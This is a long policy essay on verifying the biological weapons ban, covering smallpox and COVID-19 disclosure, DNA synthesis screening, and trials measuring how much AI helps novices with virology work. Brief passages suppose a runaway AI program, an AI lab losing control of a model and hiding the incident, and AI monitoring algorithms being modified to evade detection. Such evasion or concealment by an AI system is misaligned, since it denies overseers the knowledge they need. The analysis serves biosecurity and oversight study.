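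John Bolton, the American under secretary of state for arms control, went further in November 2001, a few weeks after someone had posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. He said that violators would not declare their secret programmes and would enjoy a "safe harbor" as members in good standing. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) argues in reply that violators would probably have stayed out of the Protocol, for fear of exposure. Inspectors would then have had no access to them, but their absence would have been conspicuous if nearly every other state had joined. Once the United States stayed out, a refusal to join would not have been evidence of a secret programme.

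President Bush had meanwhile proposed alternatives, mostly steps that states could take on their own, such as criminalizing work on biological weapons and overseeing the genetic engineering of dangerous microbes. He also proposed a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks.

Russia expressed "disappointment and anxiety" at the American decision. China waited until the last day of the session to complain that one country had made negotiation impossible, and said it would wait to see whether Washington produced the new ideas it had promised. Neither government had to show how it would have treated inspectors. Russia had kept foreigners out of its military laboratories throughout the Trilateral Process of the 1990s. It had also wanted the Protocol to define the treaty's main terms. The Americans feared that such definitions would narrow the ban and leave gaps for new technology.

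The other states could have finished the Protocol without the United States, as they were doing with the Kyoto agreement on climate change. They decided not to, because the United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and because China and Russia were unlikely to join without it, which would have left friendly states inspecting one another. The group broke up on 18 August without agreeing even on a report, because several delegations wanted the report to blame the United States by name.

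The talks might have failed anyway. About 50 countries had endorsed Tóth's text as a basis for the final negotiations, but some diplomats suspected that a few did so only because they expected the Americans to block it. Tóth had listed six areas that still needed work, including declarations and investigations.

### The Working Group

For the next 21 years the members held no negotiations on verification. In 2022 they created a Working Group to find ways to strengthen the treaty and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. Verification is one of its seven subjects. The group decides by consensus, so any one member can block its report.

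The group is also to recommend two new bodies. One would advise the members on science and technology, with experts who speak for themselves rather than their governments. The other would help poorer countries use biology for peaceful purposes and raise voluntary contributions for this work. Many developing countries care more about the second, and the negotiators have kept the two texts closely parallel so that neither side gets the body it wants before the other does.

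The draft report would set up another working group, open to all members, to develop measures for verifying compliance, possibly including legally binding ones. Even if the current talks succeed, therefore, they will not put any inspectors in place.

The Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, had hoped to finish in December 2025. By the end of that month's session, the delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of it. The British observer Richard Guthrie complains in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) that Iran kept reopening questions on which it had found no support. The members' annual meeting was due to last three days but opened and closed on the following Monday. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that Russia raised the same procedural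 objections as in the two previous years, about the part that observers may play in the meeting.

The talks went better in 2026. In February, the share of the text that delegates had accepted, formally or informally, rose from about 60 to 75 percent, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). Delegates remained divided over whether all verification measures must be legally binding or some could be voluntary.

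At the start of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm in the full meeting what they had accepted in private, and Meyer asked why governments were sending people to the private talks at all. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that US delegates questioned the wording on legally binding verification and opposed letting donors such as the European Union, which is not a member of the treaty, pay into the assistance fund. They also wanted to delete a mention of biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin. China would accept nothing weaker than having the group "acknowledge" the guidelines.

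By the end of the week the accepted share had reached 93.5 percent. This figure overstates the progress, because all the agreements are provisional and lapse if the whole report fails. Meyer had also set aside the most divisive subjects, including trade restrictions, the powers of the annual meeting, and how far the new bodies must work by consensus.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the tenth session, the last before the group's mandate expires, for 7 to 11 December 2026. Its outcome is not known as of 5 December. The annual meeting follows on 14 to 16 December, and a conference to review the treaty is due in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that failure could return members to where they were in 2021. Some delegates have begun to ask whether another forum might work better. Guthrie thinks the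 obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. It could support investigations of alleged attacks, but it does not ban states from making the weapons.

China and Russia have long called for resuming negotiations on a binding protocol. They risk little by doing so as long as Washington is reluctant. Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations in the Working Group that have objected to the general direction of the draft report, while China has been much less obstructive.

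### An AI verification system

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This astonished diplomats because American governments had resisted binding verification for 24 years. Russia called the idea "brilliant" (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

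The speech did not explain what the system would do. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave some details in Geneva that December, which The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports. DiNanno said that AI could do several things:

- help governments to compile their yearly declarations
- flag research that might be cause for concern
- watch supply chains for suspicious purchases
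- detect an attack early and help to trace its source
- improve the screening of DNA orders.

Most of these would help a government police its own territory or fill in its forms. Only the second and third would help much in detecting cheating by another state. DiNanno discussed verification at the end of his speech, calling for new thinking but not mentioning AI. The officials with him avoided a question about how to establish that such a system worked. The Trench, a blog on disarmament, found no published plan behind the proposal. The American objections of August 2026 suggest that the president's speech has not changed his negotiators' position on binding measures.

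Specialists disagree about how useful AI would be, but Fluegel knows of none who thinks AI alone could close the gap in the treaty. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that software cannot create inspection rights that the members have not agreed to. Software could still help them collect and compare the information they already share.

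AI does not solve the problem of false alarms either. A good system could read every scientific paper, customs record and satellite image that bears on the 10,000 sites, which no team of analysts could do. But if it is wrong about 5 percent of the innocent sites, it will flag 500 of them. Its developers would struggle to make it much more accurate, because they have only a few known weapons programmes to train and test it on, and much of what outsiders know about the largest came from defectors. AI also cannot detect work that leaves no trace in the material it reads.

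The promise that everyone could trust an AI monitoring system is also doubtful. If an American system flagged a laboratory outside Moscow, Russia would have no more reason to believe the result than to believe the State Department. Russian experts might be persuaded if they could examine the model and its data, but they could also learn how a weapons laboratory could avoid being flagged. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* raises a similar worry, that someone could modify the monitoring algorithms to defeat them.

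Fluegel advises the treaty's supporters to worry less about the technical details and to use the president's interest while it lasts. For example, they could ask the United States to supply poorer members with American AI tools for medical research and for preparing their declarations. This might well keep the White House interested, but it would also tie the treaty's operation to American technology companies, which would not make China any more likely to trust the results.

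### The current accusations

Without inspectors, each government relies on its own intelligence agencies. In its April 2025 compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) judged that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating the treaty. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme, developed it further, and can now produce and deliver the weapons.

The published evidence of a Russian biological weapons programme is circumstantial. Russia is spending millions of dollars to renovate a military institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists turned viruses into weapons. In its yearly declarations on biodefence, Russia reports "nothing new to declare" and has never mentioned its military sites. Russian law makes it a crime to reveal anything about the Soviet programme. All of this is consistent with a hidden weapons programme, but also with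 a secretive government renovating a purely defensive laboratory. The US government may have better evidence that it keeps secret.

The charge against China is weaker. The U.S. State Department says Chinese military medical institutions did research on toxins and biotechnology in 2024 that could have uses in weapons, and that this "raises concern" about China's compliance. It also thinks China could probably use publicly available AI tools for such work. It is more confident that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s and made weapons from anthrax, plague and other agents. China has submitted declarations every year since 1989 but has never admitted to such a programme. The United States has seen no evidence that China destroyed those weapons.

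The accused governments have mostly declined to discuss the details. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that a Russian spokeswoman said the 2021 edition of the American report lacked conclusive evidence and dismissed it as "information noise". The Washington Times (2022) reported that Chinese officials had refused, for the second year in a row, to meet American officials about the matter. The United States held no talks with Russia about it in 2024 either, though it imposed new sanctions that May.

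The treaty allows any member to call a formal meeting of all members to discuss a suspicion. Cuba did so in 1997, when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. In November 2001, after Bolton had publicly accused several countries of violations, a journalist repeatedly asked him why Washington did not call such a meeting, and got no answer. Russia called one in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and then asked the Security Council for an investigation, but only China voted with it. Russia would veto action on an American complaint to the Council about Sergiyev Posad.

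## Working with a rival against disease

Smallpox and COVID-19 endangered people in every country. Advocates of cooperation often expect such a shared threat to bring rivals together, and smallpox did. The United States and the Soviet Union helped eradicate it during the Cold War, even while the Soviet military was developing it as a weapon. Governments feared COVID-19 at least as much, yet China withheld much of what it knew.

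### The smallpox campaign

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. In May 1958, at the World Health Assembly in Minneapolis, the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the world get rid of the disease. The assembly is the yearly meeting of governments that runs the World Health Organization (WHO). Manela notes in *A Pox on Your Narrative* that Moscow had sent nobody to the assembly in the organization's first ten years.

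Zhdanov's reasons were practical. The Soviet Union had eliminated its own smallpox by 1936, but hundreds of cases a year still came in from neighbors such as Iran and Afghanistan. As long as the disease survived anywhere, every country had to keep paying for vaccination, so a single worldwide campaign would be cheaper. The Soviet government offered 25 million doses of a freeze-dried vaccine that could withstand hot climates.

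The assembly agreed, but for years it provided little money. The WHO was busy with a failing campaign against malaria, which the United States backed. *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (Henderson and Klepac, 2013), an interview with D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who later ran the smallpox campaign, describes this as a period of little progress. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, object that histories centred on Americans overlook the trial projects in India and East Pakistan and the vaccination drives in South America. They have a good case that this early work persuaded governments to pay for more.

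President Johnson gave the campaign American support in 1965. According to Manela, the Vietnam War was damaging the country's image in poorer countries, and Johnson's government wanted to show that it cared about them. The two superpowers backed the same campaign for different reasons. In 1966 the assembly considered a ten-year plan costing $180 million, of which foreign donors and the WHO would pay 30 percent. It passed with 60 votes, two more than it needed. Many governments doubted that anyone could eradicate a disease, or did not want to pay more, and Britain proposed a spending limit of $1 million. These objections had little to do with the Cold War.

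The WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, chose an American, D. A. Henderson, to lead the intensified smallpox campaign, which began in 1967. Henderson later wrote that Candau expected it to fail and wanted the United States to take the blame, but Isao Arita, the Japanese doctor who succeeded Henderson, remembered Candau as a defender of the campaign. The United States provided much of the money and many of the specialists, and the Soviet Union provided most of the vaccine. *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017) puts the Soviet contribution at more than 1.5 billion doses, used in 45 countries over twenty years.

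Neither superpower had much opportunity to cheat. Giving less than promised would have saved some money, but everyone would have noticed. Bad vaccine was a bigger problem, since perhaps 80 percent of the vaccine intended for the campaign in 1967 was seriously substandard. Dutch and Canadian laboratories helped to test samples, and by 1973 all the vaccine met the standard. The testing gave away almost no secrets, because a vaccine sample contains no information about the army of the country that made it.

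Officials in the countries that still had smallpox had reason to hide cases. In India, reports passed through a hierarchy of offices that delayed and sometimes changed them. In Somalia, officials refused to report cases until they had become epidemics. The campaign bypassed these officials by looking for cases directly. About 130,000 Indian health workers periodically searched villages, and eventually every house. At first, they found tens or hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. In Indonesia, a health worker would go to a school, hold up a picture of a child with the rash and ask the pupils if they knew anyone who had it. Children between 8 and 12 knew almost everything that happened in their villages and were happy to tell.

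The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Merka, Somalia, in October 1977. After a two-year worldwide search found no more cases, the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

### Smallpox as a weapon

Throughout the campaign, the Soviet military worked on smallpox at Zagorsk, now called Sergiyev Posad. Ken Alibek, the Biopreparat defector, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that soon after the WHO declared the disease eradicated, Soviet planners put smallpox on a list of weapons to improve by 1985. He also says a Soviet medical team sent to help India with eradication brought back a sample of the virus for the military. Specialists doubt some of Alibek's claims, and the India story rests largely on his word. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme confirms that the Soviet Union developed a smallpox weapon.

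Some of the same people worked on both efforts. In the 1970s Zhdanov chaired the council of scientists that guided research for the biological weapons programme, according to Igor Domaradskij, who was his deputy there. Zhdanov may still have been entirely sincere in 1958. The Soviet Union wanted to stop its citizens dying of smallpox, and its military wanted a weapon to use on people in other countries. A government could pursue both aims without contradiction.

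Eradication even made smallpox more valuable as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating after 1980 and fewer people were immune each year. This is equivalent to raising the reward for undetected cheating in the earlier example of a deal between two states. The doctors' cooperation increased the temptation to break the 1972 ban on biological weapons, and it gave the Americans no way to find out whether the Soviets were doing so.

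By 1984 only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, still officially kept the smallpox virus. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to the Vector institute, where officials had in 1991 denied doing smallpox research. The WHO inspected the building in 1995 and later approved it as a repository. Its inspectors checked whether the virus would be safe there and had no mandate to investigate the institute's past. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, who work at Vector, describe the Soviet gifts of vaccine and the move of the collection without mentioning the weapons programme.

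In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. The authorities vaccinated the town and did not tell the WHO. The outside world learned the details in 2002, when Zilinskas and another American researcher, Jonathan Tucker, published a secret Soviet report on the outbreak. A former Soviet deputy health minister has said a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea caused the outbreak. Other specialists think the first patient, who had been travelling around the sea by ship, caught a natural infection in a port. Even a natural outbreak would have been embarrassing for a country that had told the world it had eliminated smallpox 35 years before.

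In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus. Britain informed the WHO, set up an inquiry and later published the report. Britain's open political system probably helped, since the story would have been hard to keep out of the newspapers. But Britain also had much less to hide, because the laboratory's research was legal and the WHO already knew about it.

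### The first weeks of COVID-19

China had concealed a new disease before, hiding the extent of the SARS epidemic for months in 2002 and 2003. The WHO's members adopted stricter rules in 2005, and a state must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak may be an international emergency.

SARS also brought American and Chinese doctors closer together. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stationed staff in Beijing and helped train Chinese epidemiologists. When Ebola broke out in West Africa in 2014, both countries sent people to fight it, and they later helped the African Union set up its own disease agency. This cooperation was shrinking before COVID-19. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in China had fallen from about 47 to 14 since President Trump took office in 2017. An American who trained epidemiologists inside China's disease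 agency had left in July 2019, and nobody replaced her. The CDC denied that her absence had delayed news of the outbreak.

China disclosed the outbreak in this order:

| Date | What China made known |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Wuhan's health authority announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause |
| 3 January 2020 | Beijing gave the WHO its first details, reporting 44 cases |
| 9 January | State media said that a new coronavirus was responsible |
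| 11 January | A team in Shanghai published the virus's genome |
| 20 January | A government expert confirmed that the virus spread between people |
| 23 January | The government closed off Wuhan |

The WHO found the first announcement on the internet and had to ask Beijing about it. The Shanghai team published the genome without official permission, and the authorities closed its laboratory the next day for "rectification". According to an Associated Press investigation in June 2020, three government laboratories had already decoded the genome, and officials had withheld it for more than a week. On 14 January the head of China's National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the virus might be spreading between people. The public heard this six days later. In Wuhan, police had reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues about the disease.

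This was still much faster than in 2003, and vaccine makers in other countries started work within days of seeing the genome. But even a delay of one or two weeks matters when infections are doubling every few days. The delay arose partly because officials in Wuhan also kept bad news from Beijing, so the national government could not pass it on.

### The search for the origin

China was even less forthcoming about how the pandemic began. When a WHO team visited Wuhan in early 2021, it asked for the original records of 174 early patients but received only a summary. That July the WHO proposed a second study that would include audits of Wuhan's laboratories, and China rejected it. The WHO then set up a scientific advisory group, which has been asking for information ever since. ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026) reports that China still has not supplied crucial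 details about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets or the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. In 2026, 23 of the group's 27 members wrote in *Nature* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source, but that nobody can be certain without the missing information. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *WHO wordplay on COVID origins*, objects that they cannot say where the evidence points when they know much of it is missing. This is a fair objection to confidently ruling out a laboratory accident, since most of the evidence for one would be in records that China has not released. It does less to weaken the positive evidence for an animal source, such as the many early cases around a market that sold live wild animals.

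China's secrecy is not good evidence of a laboratory accident, because an outbreak that began in the market trade in wildlife would also embarrass the government. That trade was a known danger after SARS, which also came from animals, and officials had failed to control it. A state may refuse inspection for reasons other than the one its accusers suspect, as Iraq did before 2003.

Washington has not shared everything either. In early 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that the pandemic was more likely to have started with a laboratory leak. The WHO asked senior American officials for their intelligence and received no answer, according to News.ru's *Washington Ignored the WHO's Request on the Coronavirus* (2026). Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's best-known infectious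 disease expert, of promoting the theory of a natural origin. Both governments use the question against opponents, so Chinese officials have little reason to expect a fair hearing if they disclose information.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which is meant to prevent another disjointed response like the one to COVID-19. They left its most contentious part, the sharing of pathogens, to a later annex. Under the proposed system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous microbes, and in return would receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and medicines. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of their production, at least half of it donated.

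The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026) describes the main dispute. Many developing countries, especially in Africa, want a guarantee that they will receive the products if they share the data. European countries with large drug industries warn that compulsory sharing could stifle research. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and now have until May 2027. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with what participants called significant progress. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds for January, February and March.

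States cannot sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and it takes effect 30 days after 60 of them ratify it, according to Xinhua's *WHO chief calls for deal on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system* (2026). Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chairs an independent panel on pandemics, thinks this could take another two or three years.

The United States will not be among them under its current policy. It left the WHO in January 2026 and took no part in finalizing the agreement. In September it blocked consensus on a non-binding UN declaration on pandemics, objecting to "divisive ideologies" and to passages about the annex, according to the Associated Press' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness*. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against it. China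 is not one of the two abstaining countries that allAfrica names.

Beijing supported the agreement in 2025 and promised the WHO $500 million over five years. The agreement would require China to give up little secrecy, because nothing in it would let the WHO enter a Chinese laboratory uninvited. The annex would reward a country for sharing a virus, which might have sped up the release of the COVID-19 genome, but it would do much less to make a government explain where the virus came from.

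### Reporting an accident at home

Suppose a government is deciding whether to report an accident. If it reports, it loses 4 from blame and gains 1 from foreign help, for a net loss of 3. If it hides the accident, it loses nothing if the secret holds and 6 if it comes out, because other countries will also be angry about the lie. If q is the chance of exposure, the average loss from hiding is 6q, so the government does better to report only if q is above 0.5.

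If the disease began in another country, the government is not blamed for it. Reporting is then worth 1, so the government should report whatever the value of q. This is why American and Soviet doctors could work together in India, and Americans and Chinese in West Africa, more easily than their governments could admit to outbreaks at home.

A state may also find it much harder to hide an outbreak than to hide its cause. In Sverdlovsk in 1979 and in Wuhan in 2019, sick people filled the hospitals, and no government could have hidden that for long. Both governments admitted that people were ill but withheld much of the evidence about the cause, which was in buildings and files they controlled. Similarly, the Soviet government announced the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 only after instruments in Sweden had detected the radiation.

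Other states can make reporting more attractive by punishing it less. If the loss from blame were only 2, the government in the example would report whenever q was above about 0.17. But other states often discourage reporting. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa.

An AI incident may be easier to hide than an epidemic. If a criminal group used an AI model to attack banks in both countries, Washington and Beijing would each have good reason to warn the other through their new incident channel. But if a Chinese or American company lost control of a model inside its own data centre, there might be no victims abroad, and the company could delete the records. A lack of warnings through the channel would therefore be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

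The two governments could make honest reports more likely by separating the warning from the explanation. A state would first say what was spreading and how to stop it, without having to say who was at fault. For a virus, it would report the genome and whether people can infect one another. For a runaway AI program, it might report which systems the program attacks and how to recognise it. The other country could then protect itself, although it would not learn how to prevent the next accident.

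Better detection from outside would also help, as it did when smallpox workers questioned schoolchildren instead of waiting for officials. Companies whose computers are attacked can compare what they see, and staff at AI laboratories can speak up if the law protects them, though such protection is much weaker in China. Each government also needs to know about an accident before it can warn the other, so it needs rules that require its own companies and local officials to report accidents, and it must avoid punishing them when they do.

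## Screening DNA orders in the United States and China

A government can reduce the number of outbreaks it might have to admit to by controlling who can buy dangerous DNA. Biologists seldom make long pieces of DNA themselves. They send a sequence to a supplier, and the DNA arrives by post. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered parts of the smallpox genome this way, as Gerhard recounts in *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. Many suppliers now use synthesis screening, which has four steps:

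1. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
2. The company checks who the customer is and where they work.
3. If the sequence or the customer looks suspicious, an employee asks what the DNA is for and whether the customer has authority to use it.
4. The company ships the order, delays it or refuses it, and may report the customer to the authorities.

A vaccine researcher may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a match in the first step only starts an enquiry. The third step is the slowest because it requires a person's judgement.

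A virus is a length of genetic code in a protein shell. The codes of many dangerous viruses are public, but a code on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone turns it into a molecule. In 2002 scientists built the poliovirus genome from scratch for $300,000. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by IFP, an American think tank that favours compulsory screening. IFP compared more than 200 points at which governments might intervene, including sales of pipettes and safety cabinets, and found DNA orders the most promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and each order identifies the buyer and the sequence they want. Screening does much less to stop someone who steals a pathogen or collects one from nature.

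### What AI adds to the danger

AI models do better than most virologists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it, while recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that one OpenAI model beat 94 percent of virologists on questions in their own specialities.

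In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI help scored 28 percent, better than the experts but far below the models alone, though only ten people took the written tests. The gap between the beginners and the models suggests that beginners often cannot get a good answer out of a model or recognise one.

Laboratory work also requires manual skill, and the best test of it so far is a trial by the American non-profit Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus, working with a harmless one. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters,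 and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups received training only in safety and, before the trial began, in how to use AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help with growing cells, since 69 percent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 percent of the internet group, though chance could explain that gap. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

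The trial makes a very large effect unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would first have to set up.

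In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and then assemble them by hand. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found from the laboratory notebooks that many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate for the manual part was up to 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

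The AI models in the 2025 trial often gave bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues, from the non-profit SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is good evidence that the trial understates what a beginner could do with AI now, but only a new trial with current models could show by how much. The people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable, in which case better advice would not give everyone else a 41 percent chance.

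In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience was never much protection against biological misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. Most of Active Site's beginners failed even at simplified tasks, which is evidence against this claim, but they had only eight weeks and a determined person could take longer.

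In November 2026, the developers of Beam, a new AI model, asked 20 people without scientific training to plan on paper how to reconstruct a virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Seventeen of the plans scored zero. This small test gives some reassurance about untrained people, but three plans scored above zero, and because every participant had AI, the test doesn't measure how much AI helped.

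People with training may gain more from AI, since they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. In a 33-participant trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates planned a biological catastrophe on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. Even the best plans were not fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists, although they are the people AI is most likely to make dangerous first.

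AI can also design viruses that do not exist in nature. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published work by a Stanford University team that used Evo, a family of AI models trained on genetic code, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team based its designs on a well-studied natural virus. It built and tested 302 of them, and 16 worked, according to IBTimes UK's *First AI to Design Brand New Viruses Leads Scientists to Warn*. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* explains that Evo's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the newer version's training data, and that this version performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. The experiment therefore does not show that AI can design a human disease.

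Screening software that looks for known pathogens may miss a dangerous AI-designed sequence that resembles nothing in its database. But the Stanford team had to turn hundreds of its designs into physical DNA to find out which ones worked, so AI design currently creates more orders for suppliers to check.

### The proposal for parallel rules

Shortly before the two governments' AI talks in 2026, ChinaTalk proposed that Washington and Beijing each require companies at home to screen DNA orders. They would first agree on a minimum standard covering which orders companies must check, how long a sequence must be to require screening, which pathogens and toxins count, and what customers must reveal about themselves. Each government would then demonstrate its cooperation by reporting totals to the other, such as how many orders its companies had screened and how many a person had reviewed. At first,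 each would deal privately with its own suspicious customers.

The totals could mislead. Suppose ten large companies fill 90 percent of a country's orders and 90 small ones fill the rest. If only the large companies screen orders, the government can truthfully report either that 90 percent of orders are screened or that 10 percent of companies screen them. According to ChinaTalk, such differences would not matter much as long as each side could see real progress. But they matter to an attacker, who needs only one careless company, however small.

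ChinaTalk supports its case with two figures but gives no source for either. One is that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers. IFP's count is close, with 33 percent of about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA in China, 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the European Union. This count of companies does not measure how much DNA they sell.

The other figure, that firms with roughly 80 percent of the world's capacity already screen voluntarily, seems to come from the industry. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American research consortium EBRC, attributes an estimate of about 80 percent to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the suppliers' group, and adds that the true share of DNA that suppliers screen is unknown. The figure is at least four years old, and it measures the members' share of capacity, not how well they screen.

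IFP also uses 80 percent, but as a target for the share of *companies* that screen. In its model of an attacker's choices, raising that share from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can easily find a company that does not screen. The benefit rises quickly above 50 or 60 percent. If every supplier outside China screened and none in China did, coverage would be 67 percent, which is useful but short of the target.

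### Existing rules in the two countries

Companies began screening DNA orders before governments required it. The consortium dates from 2009, and its members follow a common procedure for checking sequences and customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious orders. Its members include two of the largest Chinese suppliers, GenScript and BGI, whose subsidiary joined in 2017. But the consortium depends on its members' fees, and it cannot audit them, punish them or require other companies to join.

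Companies can screen DNA orders with the Common Mechanism, free software from a Swiss-based non-profit called IBBIS. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes it as an open-source program that flags matches at least 50 base pairs (letters of the genetic code) long. Because the program is open-source, engineers in either country can examine how it works. If both governments recommended it, they would have a common starting point without exchanging customer data.

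China has no national rule that requires companies to screen DNA orders. Article 63 of its Biosecurity Law orders government departments and military bodies to monitor people who obtain, make or transfer organisms, equipment or technologies usable for bioterrorism or biological weapons. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing could read this as a call for screening. Article 63 would give officials a legal basis for a screening rule, but it places the duty to monitor on them rather than on companies.

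The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 show that Chinese and American experts can write a common text on biosecurity. Tianjin University drew them up with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies. The guidelines set out ten voluntary principles for codes of conduct, on matters such as weighing the risk of misuse and training staff, and place no obligation on DNA suppliers. American delegates nevertheless tried to remove a mention of them from the biological weapons talks in August 2026. This episode supports ChinaTalk's advice to keep screening out of such forums, where it could get caught up in old disputes about inspection and cheating.

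The United States has recently gone further than China. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy under which scientists with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

- screen every order of 50 or more letters with software that a federal agency has tested
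- verify its customers
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Private laboratories and companies that take no federal research money can still buy from anyone. A later president could also drop the policy, as the Trump administration dropped the one it inherited. Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have called for such a law in an open letter that GEN (2026) published in June.

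Chinese scientists could read about these weaknesses in their own press. *The United States Issues New Rules on Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), an article in China Science Daily, reported that Stanford biologist Drew Endy considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the agency responsible for the standards would get enough money. If Beijing wants to copy the policy, it can learn what it needs from a newspaper, without American officials sharing any secrets.

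### Why both governments might want it

The United States and China are competing for power, but neither wants a terrorist or a careless laboratory to have a pandemic virus. They acted on that interest in 2004, when they and Russia voted for a UN Security Council resolution that requires every state to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

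China has an additional reason. Its leading models have weaker safeguards against biological misuse, and many are open-weight, so users can remove them. Anyone who misused such a model inside China would endanger Chinese people first. *AI Generates Functional Viruses from Scratch for the First Time* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, devoted much of its account of the Stanford experiment to biosecurity, though this is only weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

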